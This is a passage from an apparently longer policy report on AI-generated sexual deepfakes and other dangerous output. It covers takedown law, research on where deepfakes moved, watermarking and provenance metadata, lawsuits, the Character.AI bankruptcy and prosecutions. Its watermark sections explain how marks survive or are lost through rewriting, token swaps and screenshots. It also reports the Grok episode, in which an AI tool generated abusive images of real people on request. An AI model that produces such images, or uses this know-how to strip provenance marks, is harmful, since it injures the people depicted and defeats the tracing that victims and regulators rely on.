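Platforms that act within 48 hours will sometimes remove pictures that should have stayed up. Pfefferkorn describes the Act's incentives as "shoot first, ask questions never". A company can be fined for wrongly keeping a post up, but the Act protects it if it wrongly removes one in good faith.

Suppose a lawful post is worth one dollar to a platform and the FTC penalises one missed request in 1,000. Ignoring a valid request then costs the platform about $53 on average. The platform therefore loses less money by removing the post unless it is more than 98 percent sure the request is unfounded. Paying someone to investigate would cost more than the post is worth.

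The people most at risk are those whose lawful pictures someone else wants removed. Pfefferkorn mentions sex workers, transgender people, and critics of the government. Trump told Congress that he would use the law for himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs an American helpline for victims of intimate image abuse, warned that the TAKE IT DOWN Act has no safeguards against false complaints and leaves people whose lawful content is removed with little recourse. Copyright law lets the person who posted the material file a counter-notice, but the Act doesn't require platforms to offer any standard appeal. Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act is US Law* adds that abusive requests could damage trust in the law.

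Meta's figures show that large platforms make mistakes when they remove nudity. In the last quarter of 2025, users appealed against 894,000 of Meta's decisions on adult nudity and sexual activity, and it later restored 750,000 of the items, or 84 percent. The 84 percent isn't an error rate for all removals, because people seldom appeal when they know they broke the rules. The figures also cover Meta's general nudity policy and predate the removal duty.

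Supporters of fast removal reply that leaving an unlawful picture online does far more harm than temporarily hiding a lawful one. For this reason, Harlan and colleagues recommend that platforms remove a reported picture first and verify the report afterwards.

This reply is convincing for an explicit picture of a private person, because losing it for a few days usually does the poster little harm. It is weaker for speech that quickly loses its value. A satirical picture of a candidate restored two days after an election has missed most of its audience, just as a late removal does little for a victim. A sex worker may permanently lose income while her pictures are down. The case for removing first therefore depends on appeals being decided within hours, which the Act does not require of platforms.

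Li told Hindi that legal pressure could fix the failure her audit documented, but that a law demanding fast removal risks collateral damage. She added that victims still have to find, document, and report the pictures, then start again when they reappear elsewhere.

### Where deepfakes went after MrDeepfakes closed

Lawmakers also have to deal with material reappearing elsewhere, because pressure on one site may cause displacement, where the activity moves to another site. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro looked for displacement in the spring of 2025. The House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April, which made it almost certain to become law. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed after a service provider cut it off. The researchers treated the two events as one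 and studied three other sites: 4chan, an anonymous message board, and two that they call Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors.

They had to estimate how many posts the deepfake sections of these sites would have received if neither event had happened. They used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of the same site's other pornographic sections, chosen so that its weekly posts followed those of the deepfake section before 28 April. Suppose that before that date the deepfake section had 1,000 posts a week and two other sections had 800 and 1,300. A mix of 60 percent of the first and 40 percent of the second also gives 1,000. If the two later have 850 and 1,350 posts, the mix predicts 1,050 for the deepfake section. If that section actually has 1,800, the estimated effect is 750 extra posts a week.

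To test whether such a gap could be ordinary fluctuation, the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the other sections as if the law had targeted it. They then ranked the sections by how far each had departed from its mix, adjusting for how well the mix had fitted beforehand.

| Site and section | Average change in posts per week | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
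| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

Website A also gained about 111 more newly active contributors a week than the mix predicted. The increase on 4chan is relevant because people use its request board mostly to ask for fakes. In 86 percent of a random sample of 1,000 opening posts, the poster asked for one, often of a girlfriend, wife, coworker or classmate.

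On Website B, the number of posts tagged "AI-generated" rose, while the changes in the other two sections were within the normal range. Users choose their own tags, so some may have tried to attract less attention by no longer labelling their pictures as fakes or celebrities. The "AI-generated" tag may also include pictures of people who do not exist, which harm no identifiable victim.

It is much harder to show that the Act and the closure caused the increases. On Website A, the number of posts began to diverge from the prediction in mid-March, well before the House vote. Users may have anticipated the law, or they may have reacted to a British deadline on 16 March for platforms to assess the risk of illegal content. When the researchers moved the starting date back to that day, the estimated increase was 763 posts a week, but this can't show which law was responsible, if either was. 4chan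 was offline from 14 to 25 April, so its data around the vote are hard to interpret.

Another weakness is that the comparison sections contain mostly ordinary pornography, so they don't account for improvements in AI image tools. If better image generators appeared that spring, deepfake posts would have grown faster than posts in the other sections even without a new law. A good match before April makes this less of a concern but does not rule it out.

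MrDeepfakes was also too small to explain the increase. According to the count that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro use, it had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or about 134 a week, although it was probably busier towards the end. Website A alone gained more than five times as many posts a week. Unless former MrDeepfakes users posted far more often after they moved, most of the increase came from somewhere else. The study is therefore better evidence that the law and the closure failed to reduce deepfakes on these sites than that they caused the growth.

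Earlier closures also led to new sites or moved activity abroad. MrDeepfakes launched a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum. In 2018, two large sex advertising sites closed within weeks of new American laws against trafficking, and within months advertisements had increased on sites outside American jurisdiction.

The data end in September 2025, eight months before platforms had to remove anything under the Act, so they show how people reacted to a criminal ban and the prospect of enforcement, not whether notice and removal works. Notice and removal probably works differently on each of these sites. Website B appears to honour removal requests and lists more than 700 sites, models and publishers whose material it will not host. Posts on 4chan usually vanish within days, often before anyone could process a request, though users may already have saved the pictures.

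Website A offers no way to request removal and seems to ignore both copyright notices and requests under the Act. Its hosting records point to Belize, so the FTC would struggle to collect a penalty from it. A woman whose picture is on the site can ask Google to stop showing the page in searches for her name, but the picture stays up.

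## Watermarks, provenance records and tracing the maker

Even when a site ignores every removal request, the victim, her school and the police may want to know who made the picture. They could try to establish whether AI generated it, which service was used, and which user requested it. Most technology for marking AI content can help with only the first two questions. Identifying the user normally requires the service's account logs or a watermark with a different code for each user.

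Suppose a girl finds a fake nude of herself, and a checking tool detects an AI company's watermark in it. She can now prove to her principal that the picture is fake, which some victims have struggled to do, but she still doesn't know which classmate made it.

| Evidence | Made by AI? | Which service? | Which user? | Survives a screenshot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark shared by all of a service's users | Yes | Usually | No | Often |
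| Signed metadata | Yes | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Watermark with a code for each user | Yes | Yes | The account | Often |
| Account log | Only once someone knows which service to ask | Same | The account | Unaffected, since the service keeps it |

### Counting green words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and often several tokens would work equally well. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues proposed leaving a pattern in these choices in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before each token, software picks a random-looking share of the vocabulary, called the green list, and makes the model somewhat more likely to choose from it. The list changes at every step because it depends on the text so far (*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, 2026). Readers see nothing unusual, but a detector with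 the secret key can rebuild each list and count how many tokens were green.

A text of T tokens that nobody has watermarked should contain about gT green ones by chance. The detector measures how far the count exceeds that:

z = (hits − gT) / √(Tg(1 − g))

In the invented examples below, half the vocabulary is green at each step. The last column gives a normal-curve estimate of how often unmarked text would score at least as high.

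| Text | Tokens | Hits | z | Chance without a watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short message | 40 | 26 (65%) | 1.9 | 1 in 35 |
| Factual paragraph | 200 | 110 (55%) | 1.4 | 1 in 13 |
| Chatty paragraph | 200 | 130 (65%) | 4.2 | 1 in 90,000 |
| Long essay | 1,000 | 650 (65%) | 9.5 | Below 1 in a billion billion |

The short message and the chatty paragraph have the same share of green tokens, but only the paragraph is long enough for that share to be convincing. A school accusing a pupil shouldn't take the "1 in 90,000" false-alarm rate literally, because *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) warns that z-scores are imprecise and produce more false alarms than the formula predicts.

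The pattern can survive some editing. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* gives the example of an attacker who replaces 200 of 1,000 green tokens. Each replacement can also stop the next token from counting as green, so at least 600 green tokens remain and z is still about 6.3. The example favours detection because ordinary marked text starts with far fewer green tokens.

Anthropic now uses a related method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. When several words would do, Claude chooses between them using a secret key and the few preceding words in place of a random number. It has no list of favoured words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says the mark is weaker in short or factual passages and in code, where the model has fewer free choices, and that a complete rewrite removes it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the drafters of the EU's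 code on marking settled on a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

These limits make text watermarks a poor way to trace weapon instructions. Quantities and chemical names leave a model little choice of words, and someone can follow a recipe without posting it where a detector might find it.

### How SynthID marks an image

Google DeepMind's SynthID adds its watermark after a model has finished the picture. One neural network, the encoder, changes the pixels by amounts too small to notice, and another, the decoder, looks for those changes. Google trains both networks on pictures that it has cropped, compressed and otherwise altered, so that the decoder learns to find the watermark despite these edits. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system had marked more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025.

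Researchers tested a version of the watermark made for partner companies, using 10,000 photographs and 30 ordinary edits, including rotation, added text and photo filters. They set the detection threshold so that it would wrongly flag about one unmarked picture in 1,000.

| System | Detected after edits of random strength | Detected after the strongest edits |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID | 99.98% | 99.72% |
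| Best of seven rivals | 90.62% | 83.37% |

Google was testing its own product, and a watermark survives a pupil's cropping much more easily than a deliberate attempt to destroy it. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. Skilled attackers may also forge a watermark, which could make a real photograph look fake.

One false alarm per 1,000 pictures is also too many for some uses. A platform checking 100 million genuine photos a day would wrongly flag about 100,000 of them. If police mistook a real abuse photograph for an AI fake, they might not look for the child.

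SynthID can also carry a hidden code, called a payload, which Google can use to tell its models and partner companies apart. Other researchers have tested schemes that give each user a number. The partner version of SynthID has room for 136 bits, and 34 bits are enough to distinguish 17 billion accounts, so a service could repeat each account number four times in the payload.

It would need some such repetition because one wrong bit in an account number could point to the wrong person. After ordinary edits, the decoder read 99.59 percent of individual bits correctly. If the errors were independent, it would read all 136 bits correctly only 57 percent of the time.

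### Signed metadata and how it gets lost

C2PA, an open standard from the industry coalition of the same name, attaches a record to the file instead of hiding a signal in the picture. According to OpenAI, the record can include which tool created the file and when, along with other details of its history. The company that issues the record signs it cryptographically, so software can confirm who issued it and detect any later change. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) notes that a draft of the EU's code also encouraged developers to record what kind of edit the AI had made.

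A valid signature is stronger evidence than a statistical score, but the signed record is easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that uploading a picture, resizing it, changing its format or taking a screenshot can remove the record. The picture looks the same afterwards, but the time, tool and editing history are gone. A surviving watermark may still identify the service, but it doesn't restore those details.

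OpenAI began adding SynthID watermarks to its images in May 2026, alongside C2PA metadata. Anyone can upload a picture to its public checker, which looks for both. OpenAI warns that its models may have made a picture even if the checker finds neither, because someone may have stripped the metadata or degraded the watermark. The checker also covers only OpenAI's output. A victim would have to upload the fake picture to check it, and would probably find nothing if it came from an undressing site.

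### Whether platforms keep and show the marks

Few people will run a suspicious picture through a checker, so most viewers depend on the platform to read the marks. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues collected the policies of 40 social platforms in spring 2025 and found that 18 described labelling AI content (*Governance of AI-Generated Content*, 2026).

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested four of the largest platforms on 21 September 2026. They used ten AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, and posted them from new accounts. They posted only the videos to YouTube. Fifteen of the 17 files carried signals that software could read, but the platforms labelled only 36 of the 59 uploads within a day.

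| Platform | Uploads labelled |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | 7 of 17 (41%) |

Instagram had labelled only 14 percent in an earlier test by Indicator, so it may have improved a great deal, although the tests used different files. When the researchers downloaded what they could, they found that the platforms had stripped most of the original signals, but OpenAI's and Google's checkers could still detect their own signals. This would happen if uploading removes the metadata but leaves the pixel watermark.

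The results were worse for material that other people had posted. Rijsbosch and colleagues searched for terms such as "war" and "flood", examined 400 of the posts they found, and identified 43 deepfakes. Only 14 had a platform label. With so few deepfakes in the sample, the true share with labels could be anywhere from about a fifth to a half. They also counted only fakes they could recognise, so they may have missed the most convincing ones.

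A label can correct a lie about a war, but it does much less for the victim of a fake nude, whose classmates may know the picture is fake and share it anyway.

### Marking duties in Europe and California

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can read. Systems already on the market had until 2 December. A company that fails to comply can be fined €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

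The Act also requires people who make deepfakes with AI to disclose this visibly, but it exempts purely personal, non-professional use. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that this exemption could cover a large share of social media users. A boy who posts a fake of a classmate may therefore not have to label it under this rule, though other laws forbid him from making it.

A mark that only software can read is of little use to people without that software. In *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, Ball (2026) observes that a person who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company has limited its text detector to selected organisations, including regulators, police, journalists and researchers.

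California's AB 853 amended the state's AI Transparency Act in 2025 and set 2 August 2026 as the date from which large AI providers must label images, video and audio with a hidden disclosure that gives the provider, the system, the time and a unique identifier. The bill also requires large platforms, from 1 January 2027, to show users the provenance data they find and not to knowingly strip it. This platform duty addresses the gap in the September audit more directly than Europe's marking duty does. The unique identifier might also help a provider find the matching entry in its logs, although the law does not require the disclosure to name the user.

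### From a service to a person

Tracing a fake to its maker takes several steps, any of which can fail. Investigators need a copy of the fake, a watermark or other clue to the service that made it, a log that the service has kept, and an account that leads to a real person. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30 percent of fakes come from services that add a watermark, and the mark survives in 95 percent of those. The service has kept the log in 80 percent of the remaining cases, and the account identifies somebody in 60 percent of those. Investigators could then trace about 14 percent of all fakes. A watermark that always survived would add less than one percentage point, but if every service added one, the total would rise to 46 percent. Undressing sites have little reason to do so, and people who run open-weight models at home can leave the mark out.

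Tracing the maker sometimes doesn't require a watermark. During the Grok episode, people typed their requests publicly on X, under their own account names. The research group CIR examined the 20 accounts that made the most abusive requests in its one-hour sample. It lists full or partial locations for 16 of them, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Spain. Only six of the 20 had joined in 2025, so most of the heaviest users had not opened a new account to conceal their identity.

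An account's location is far from enough to identify the person running it. One of the accounts appeared to be American but had connected through the Russian version of X's Android app. CIR does not report that anyone was prosecuted. But X would have had more identifying information than CIR did, such as email addresses and, for subscribers, payment details.

Criminal cases that rest on an AI company's logs are hard to find. In the Lancaster school case, investigators seized a phone. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of children, after Instagram reported his account for distributing them. Federal investigators came closer to relying on logs in 2025, when they obtained a warrant for OpenAI's records on a ChatGPT user they suspected of running child abuse sites. He had quoted some harmless prompts to an undercover agent, but the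 investigators had apparently identified him by other means. Logs may matter more in cases that end in a guilty plea or never become public, but so far there is little evidence that they often lead to the maker of a fake nude.

### The objection from privacy

Many people have good reasons to publish anonymously. A woman might use a chatbot to polish a post about her violent husband, or an employee might use one to draft a complaint about his company. *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (2024) warns that a watermark could let a provider see where its users post their text, and that the users might have no way of knowing.

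Anthropic replies that its watermark contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the conversation. This is a good answer for a mark that all users share, but such a mark protects privacy because it can't be used to trace anyone. The answer also covers only the watermark, and a company that keeps its customers' conversations could still search them for a particular passage.

A user-specific mark would be more intrusive, because it would stay in every harmless picture or document the person shared. A forged mark could also put the blame on an innocent person. Gowal and colleagues suggest a partial defence, in which the service stores a compact fingerprint of each image it generates and accepts a mark as genuine only if the picture matches a stored fingerprint. But the service would have to keep more data about what people make, at least for a while.

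For edits to photos of people, account logs seem a better compromise than user-specific marks, provided the service deletes the logs after a fixed period and releases them only on a court order. They would support most of the same prosecutions without leaving an identifier in every file. But victims often discover fakes late, so keeping the logs for only a few weeks would be too short.

### What tracing can still prevent

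Finding the maker can stop him from making more images, though it doesn't retract existing copies. This may matter a great deal when one person has many victims, as each of the boys in Lancaster did. If they had used one hosted service that traced and banned them after the first report, they might never have made most of the later images. A banned user can open another account or move to an undressing site, so a ban is more effective if the police or the school also act.

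The threat of being traced might also deter people from making harmful requests. In the refusal threshold described earlier, deterrence would lower p, the chance that a request is harmful, without changing the recoverable share of the harm from a picture that already exists. Nobody appears to have measured this effect. The Grok episode suggests that traceability alone is a weak deterrent, since so many people made abusive requests in public from established accounts. Perhaps they didn't expect anyone to act, or didn't consider their requests abusive.

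CIR notes that abuse of ChatGPT and Google's image tool was far less visible, and that both tools mark their images. But both also restrict sexual requests, which explains the difference more obviously than the marks do. X's paywall doesn't establish whether traceability deters abuse either, because it charged users money as well as making them easier to identify.

Unlike hash lists, watermarks can work on a picture nobody has seen before. A platform could hold back any upload that contains nudity, a recognisable face and an AI watermark until somebody has reviewed it. In a public feed, this could stop a new fake before any user saw it. But many of the companies that add durable watermarks also refuse to make such pictures, so the check would mostly find the few that got past their filters. In the September audit, Grok's files carried signed metadata, but the researchers' tools found no watermark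 in the pixels, so a screenshot would have removed the only machine-readable marks they detected.

For weapon instructions, a log of users' requests is more useful than any watermark, because the request itself is the evidence. If a provider notices that a user has asked for help with a pathogen, it can suspend the account and alert the police before the user has built anything.

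## Compensation and punishment after release

A victim who knows who made a fake can sue that person, and a prosecutor can bring charges. To get money, the victim has to name a defendant whom a court can reach, show that the defendant is legally responsible, put a value on the injury, and collect. Few claims over generated images appear to have reached collection.

### One girl's two lawsuits

The New Jersey girl knew early on which classmate had used ClothOff on her photos, but Louk recounts that he never faced charges because the criminal investigation could not use what school officials had learned, and the boy and the witnesses refused to cooperate or hand over their devices. In February 2024 she sued him for $150,000 per image and the destruction of every copy. That case could not stop ClothOff from serving other customers, so in October 2025 she sued the service too. According to her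 complaint, its operators use false names, false addresses and third-party payment options to avoid being found.

Grok's victims have an easier start, as Louk points out, because nobody has to guess which tool made their pictures.

Courts also have difficulty valuing the injury in money. They can add up therapy bills and lost wages, but months of fear have no comparable record of expenses. Legislators therefore often set a sum in advance, and California allows up to $150,000. At $150,000 per image, the two boys in Lancaster would owe $52.5 million for their roughly 350 pictures, but the judge ordered $12,000.

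Large awards can exceed what a defendant is able to pay. In 2023 a Texas jury awarded $1.2 billion to a woman whose former boyfriend had spread real intimate images of her, but her own lawyer thought she was unlikely to recover it. In the United States, personal bankruptcy usually doesn't cancel a debt for wilful and malicious injury, so a boy who has no money at 15 may still be paying off the debt at 35.

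### What restitution has paid victims of child abuse images

Victims of recorded child abuse began claiming money from people who possess their images in about 2009, long before anyone sued over AI fakes. A woman known in court as Amy was a child when her uncle abused her and photographed it. She put her losses at about $3.4 million, mostly lost earnings and therapy. Doyle Paroline, who had never met her, pleaded guilty to possessing child abuse images, including two of her. She asked the court to make him pay for all her losses. The trial judge awarded nothing, because nobody could show what his two copies had added to those losses. An appeals court then held him liable for the full amount.

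In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that a possessor owes an amount that reflects his relative role in causing the losses, and that it should be neither severe nor merely token. Judges may consider how many other offenders have been convicted or probably will be, how many images the defendant had and whether he passed them on, but the Court gave no formula. Investigators had by then found Amy's pictures in more than 3,200 cases. Splitting her losses equally would come to about $1,060 per case, and she would have had to make a claim in every one to recover the full amount.

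The Amy, Vicky, and Andy Act of 2018 kept the idea of a share but set a minimum. Courts must now order each person convicted of trafficking in such images, which includes possessing them, to pay at least $3,000 to each victim who proves losses, until she has recovered those losses in full. A victim who would rather not pursue offenders one at a time can take a single payment of $35,000, adjusted for inflation, from a government reserve that offenders help to fund. Amy would need the minimum payment from more than 1,100 defendants to recover her losses, and the single payment would cover about 1 percent of them.

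How much a victim collects depends heavily on whether the offenders who are caught have money. The New York Times Magazine reported in 2013 that Amy had received more than $1 million, most of it from one unusually wealthy defendant. Many offenders pay little. The US Government Accountability Office found that criminals of all kinds owed $110 billion in federal restitution at the end of fiscal year 2016, and prosecutors considered $100 billion of it uncollectible. Totals for what victims have collected under the 2018 Act are hard to find.

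This system works only if somebody recognises the victim. Analysts know Amy's pictures because they have circulated for decades. A new fake of a schoolgirl belongs to no known series, so if police find it on a stranger's laptop in another state, probably nobody will tell her. American law treats an altered sexual picture of an identifiable child as child pornography, so she could claim restitution if she learned of the case. Restitution would pay for costs such as therapy, making somewhat more of the harm recoverable, but it would not compensate her for the distress that therapy fails to relieve.

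### Lawsuits over fakes of adults

American adults have a federal right, created in 2022, to sue people who disclose intimate images of them without consent. Congress designed it for leaked real images, and it is doubtful whether it covers fakes. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers fakes but gives victims no right to sue. The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026, would let victims of fakes sue.

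| Federal law | Images covered | What a victim can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Restitution under the 2018 Act | Child abuse images | At least $3,000 from each convicted offender, up to her losses |
| Right to sue from 2022 | Real intimate images | Actual losses or $150,000 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Real and fake intimate images | Removal, but no damages |
| DEFIANCE Act (not yet law) | Sexual deepfakes | $150,000, or $250,000 if linked to assault, stalking or harassment; or actual losses |

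The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue anyone who knowingly made a deepfake, shared it, or requested and received it, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*. Victims could use a pseudonym and would have 10 years to sue from discovering the image or turning 18, whichever came later. The long deadline suits fakes, which victims often discover late. But CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on deepfake porn bill* reports that the bill was still stalled in the House on 17 November, when Hilton returned to ask for a vote. Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* warns that the bill's supporters will have to start again if the House doesn't vote before Congress adjourns.

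A public lawsuit has so far achieved more against undressing sites than the girl's private one. San Francisco's city attorney sued 16 of them in August 2024, including ClothOff. Louk, who works in that office, reports that most are no longer accessible and that two agreed to shut down permanently. The city asked the court to close the sites. Closing them may prevent future images but doesn't compensate anyone already pictured. Victims have also sued xAI, but by early December there was no sign of a damages award over Grok's images.

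### Whether a developer answers for its users' pictures

A victim who can't collect from a classmate will seek compensation from the company behind the tool. In the United States, that company may invoke Section 230, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Since the appeals court decision in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), judges have applied this protection even to services that knew the material was illegal.

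It is unclear who "provides" a generated picture, because the user supplies a photo and an instruction and the model generates the naked body. Section 230 does not protect anyone responsible, even in part, for creating the content, which favours the victim. A developer can reply that its software follows every instruction neutrally and that the user alone chose to break the law. Several appeals courts ask whether a service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. A fake nude is usually unlawful because of the nudity, which the model adds, so the victim seems to have the better argument. Louk considers the matter clear for sites that advertise undressing, but courts have yet to settle it for general-purpose image editors.

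Section 230 also has an exception for intellectual property. Appeals courts disagree on whether it covers state laws that let people control the use of their likeness. Under the decisions Louk cites, such a claim could go ahead in New Jersey but fail in California.

Even without Section 230, the victim must show why the developer should pay. She might argue that it designed the product badly or acted carelessly. The refusals by Grok's rivals in the Reuters tests would help her, because they suggest a safer design was available. The developer would answer that a user's deliberate wrongdoing caused the harm, though a court may reject this if the misuse was easy to foresee. If the claim concerned weapon instructions, the developer could also argue that the attacker would have found the same facts in a library.

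The best-known test of such arguments was a lawsuit against Character.AI over its chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's replies as protected speech. The parties settled before an appeals court could review the ruling.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Megan Garcia brought that case in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She sued both Character.AI and Google, which had invested heavily in the company, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. The alleged harm came from conversations rather than pictures, and it was irreversible.

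In January 2026 both companies agreed in principle to settle with several families. Fortune (2026) reported that the filings contained no admission of liability and that the companies disclosed no terms, so outsiders can't tell what the families received or which company paid. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

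Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company blamed high costs and potential legal liabilities, though the costs alone might have been enough to bankrupt it. It spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million, according to figures in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

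Investors valued Character.ai at $1 billion in 2023. At the December auction, a buyer offered just over $32 million for the platform and Disney offered $20 million for a licence and some other assets, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash. The two bids would bring in at most about $44.7 million in cash, which is less than the company's debts, not counting any damages for a death.

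The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). If the court agrees, the buyer can run the chatbots without taking on the old lawsuits, and the remaining claimants will have to seek payment from whatever money the old company has left. Secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are normally paid first. People with injury claims then usually share the rest with other unsecured creditors. In a hypothetical case where $30 million remained for $100 million of injury claims and $50 million of other unsecured debts, each claimant would get 20 cents on the dollar.

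The actual figure is unknown. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Bot Mutiny found nothing in the early filings about how the company would treat the lawsuits, and that the court was due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December. Families still suing are probably much worse off than those who had received their settlements before October, unless they can also recover from Google. A victim of a small start-up's image generator may have no second defendant to sue.

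### Prosecutions and seized websites

Criminal law can punish someone who has no money. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, publishing an intimate image without consent can bring up to two years in prison if the image shows an adult and three if it shows a minor. For a fake of an adult, prosecutors must show that the publisher intended to cause harm or did cause it. Someone who makes a fake but doesn't publish it does not commit this offence.

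American law has a similar gap for some AI-made CSAM. Louk cites a 2025 ruling in which a federal trial judge distinguished privately possessing "virtual" abuse images from distributing them. The Constitution may protect private possession when no real child appears in the images, but the judge let the distribution charge stand.

Prosecutors have begun to use the new Act. Besides the arrests in New York, they obtained a guilty plea from a man in Ohio. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized CFake.com and SOCFake.com, which published fake sexual images of famous women, and visitors to the sites now see a police notice. Prosecutors called this the first domain seizure under the Act, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*. The Act lets courts confiscate property used to commit the offence, which in this case was the web addresses.

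The case also shows how governments can reach an operator abroad. Italian police shared evidence with France under an international cybercrime treaty, and French police arrested a man in Nice whom they accuse of helping to run CFake. Investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people. Taking over a site's web address makes these files harder to find, but it doesn't delete them from the server or remove the copies users saved. The arrest probably matters more, because an operator who remains free can buy another address within minutes.

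Nobody appears to have measured whether these cases deter others. CFake had about 200,000 user accounts, and police announced one arrest. Many of those users may only have looked at pictures, which the Act doesn't punish, but someone who did upload fakes could reasonably conclude that he was unlikely to be caught. Research on other crimes generally finds that the chance of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. The earlier rise in deepfake posts after the House passed the Act also gives little sign of deterrence, although that study ended before most enforcement began. A prosecution at one school might deter pupils there, who know the offender, more than a distant seizure deters anonymous men online.

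### How the threat of damages can add safeguards

The best case for liability is that the prospect of damages may be enough to make a developer add safeguards, even if few victims are ever paid. If just one in 1,000 of Grok's estimated 3 million sexualised images had led to a $150,000 judgment, xAI would have owed $450 million. Lawsuits can also force a company to hand over internal records, which may reveal that its staff knew about a danger and that fixing it would have cost little.

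Character.AI offers some evidence for this. In late November 2025, amid multiple lawsuits from families, it barred users under 18 from its main open-ended chat feature, K-12 Dive reports. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that the company called its measures "extraordinary steps" and said they were in many respects more conservative than those of its peers. The company also faced pressure from regulators and bad publicity, so the ban can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone. Liability may have protected later users, but the ban came 13 months after Garcia sued, too late to prevent the harm that prompted the lawsuits.

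What the law requires a plaintiff to prove affects which precautions a company takes. Under the DEFIANCE Act, a defendant must have known that the person pictured did not consent, or recklessly ignored it. A developer could argue that its software made the picture automatically and that no employee knew anything about the person. That argument would be less convincing after thousands of complaints, but a company might still avoid looking for abuse, because looking would give it the knowledge that makes it liable. A rule based on whether the company took reasonable care avoids this problem, because it would reward a developer for testing its filters and acting on the results.

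Neither rule has much hold on a start-up that expects to run out of money before a jury reaches a verdict.

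## Combining safeguards in frontier AI deployment

Most of the remedies described so far deal with images. A platform hashes the image, a victim reports it, or a judge tries to assess how much it harmed her. When a chatbot explains how to make a weapon or break into a computer network, there is no image to match and often nobody to report it. Developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, therefore rely more on prevention for this kind of information. They also combine several safeguards, because each will sometimes fail.

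### Remedies for dangerous knowledge

Someone who has received a dangerous answer usually needs further answers, materials and time to carry out an attack, so an account ban, the police or a wary supplier can still stop them. If all of these fail, how much of the damage can be repaired depends on the kind of attack.

Cyberattacks are partly reversible. Suppose a model helps someone find a flaw in a popular program. Once the program's maker issues a patch, knowing about the flaw is of little use against computers that have installed it. Victims can also change stolen passwords and restore files from backups.

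Many people install patches late. WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, spread in May 2017 through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. The British National Audit Office reported that the National Health Service in England cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. Technicians could restore the computers, but the cancellations had already delayed patients' care by weeks. When a thief steals medical records in an attack, nobody can erase the thief's copies.

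OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that AI has opened a "defender's window", a short period in which defenders can find and fix software flaws before attackers have wide access to the same abilities. Fixing flaws in that time reduces the harm a later jailbreak could do, provided the patches are also installed on older systems, such as old hospital computers.

Vaccines are the closest thing to a patch for a pandemic, but they take longer to develop, and people have to receive them one at a time. Mass vaccination against Covid-19 began about 11 months after the virus's genome was published in January 2020. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* that vaccines prevented 19.8 million of the 31.4 million deaths that would otherwise have occurred over the next year.

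That is 63 percent, about twice the best figure for removing posts from Facebook, but 11.6 million people still died that year alone. The refusal threshold depends on (1 − r)H, so when H is in the millions, the remaining harm is catastrophic even with a fairly high r. A chemical attack does not spread from person to person, which limits H, but doctors can save only the people they reach in time.

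### How layers combine

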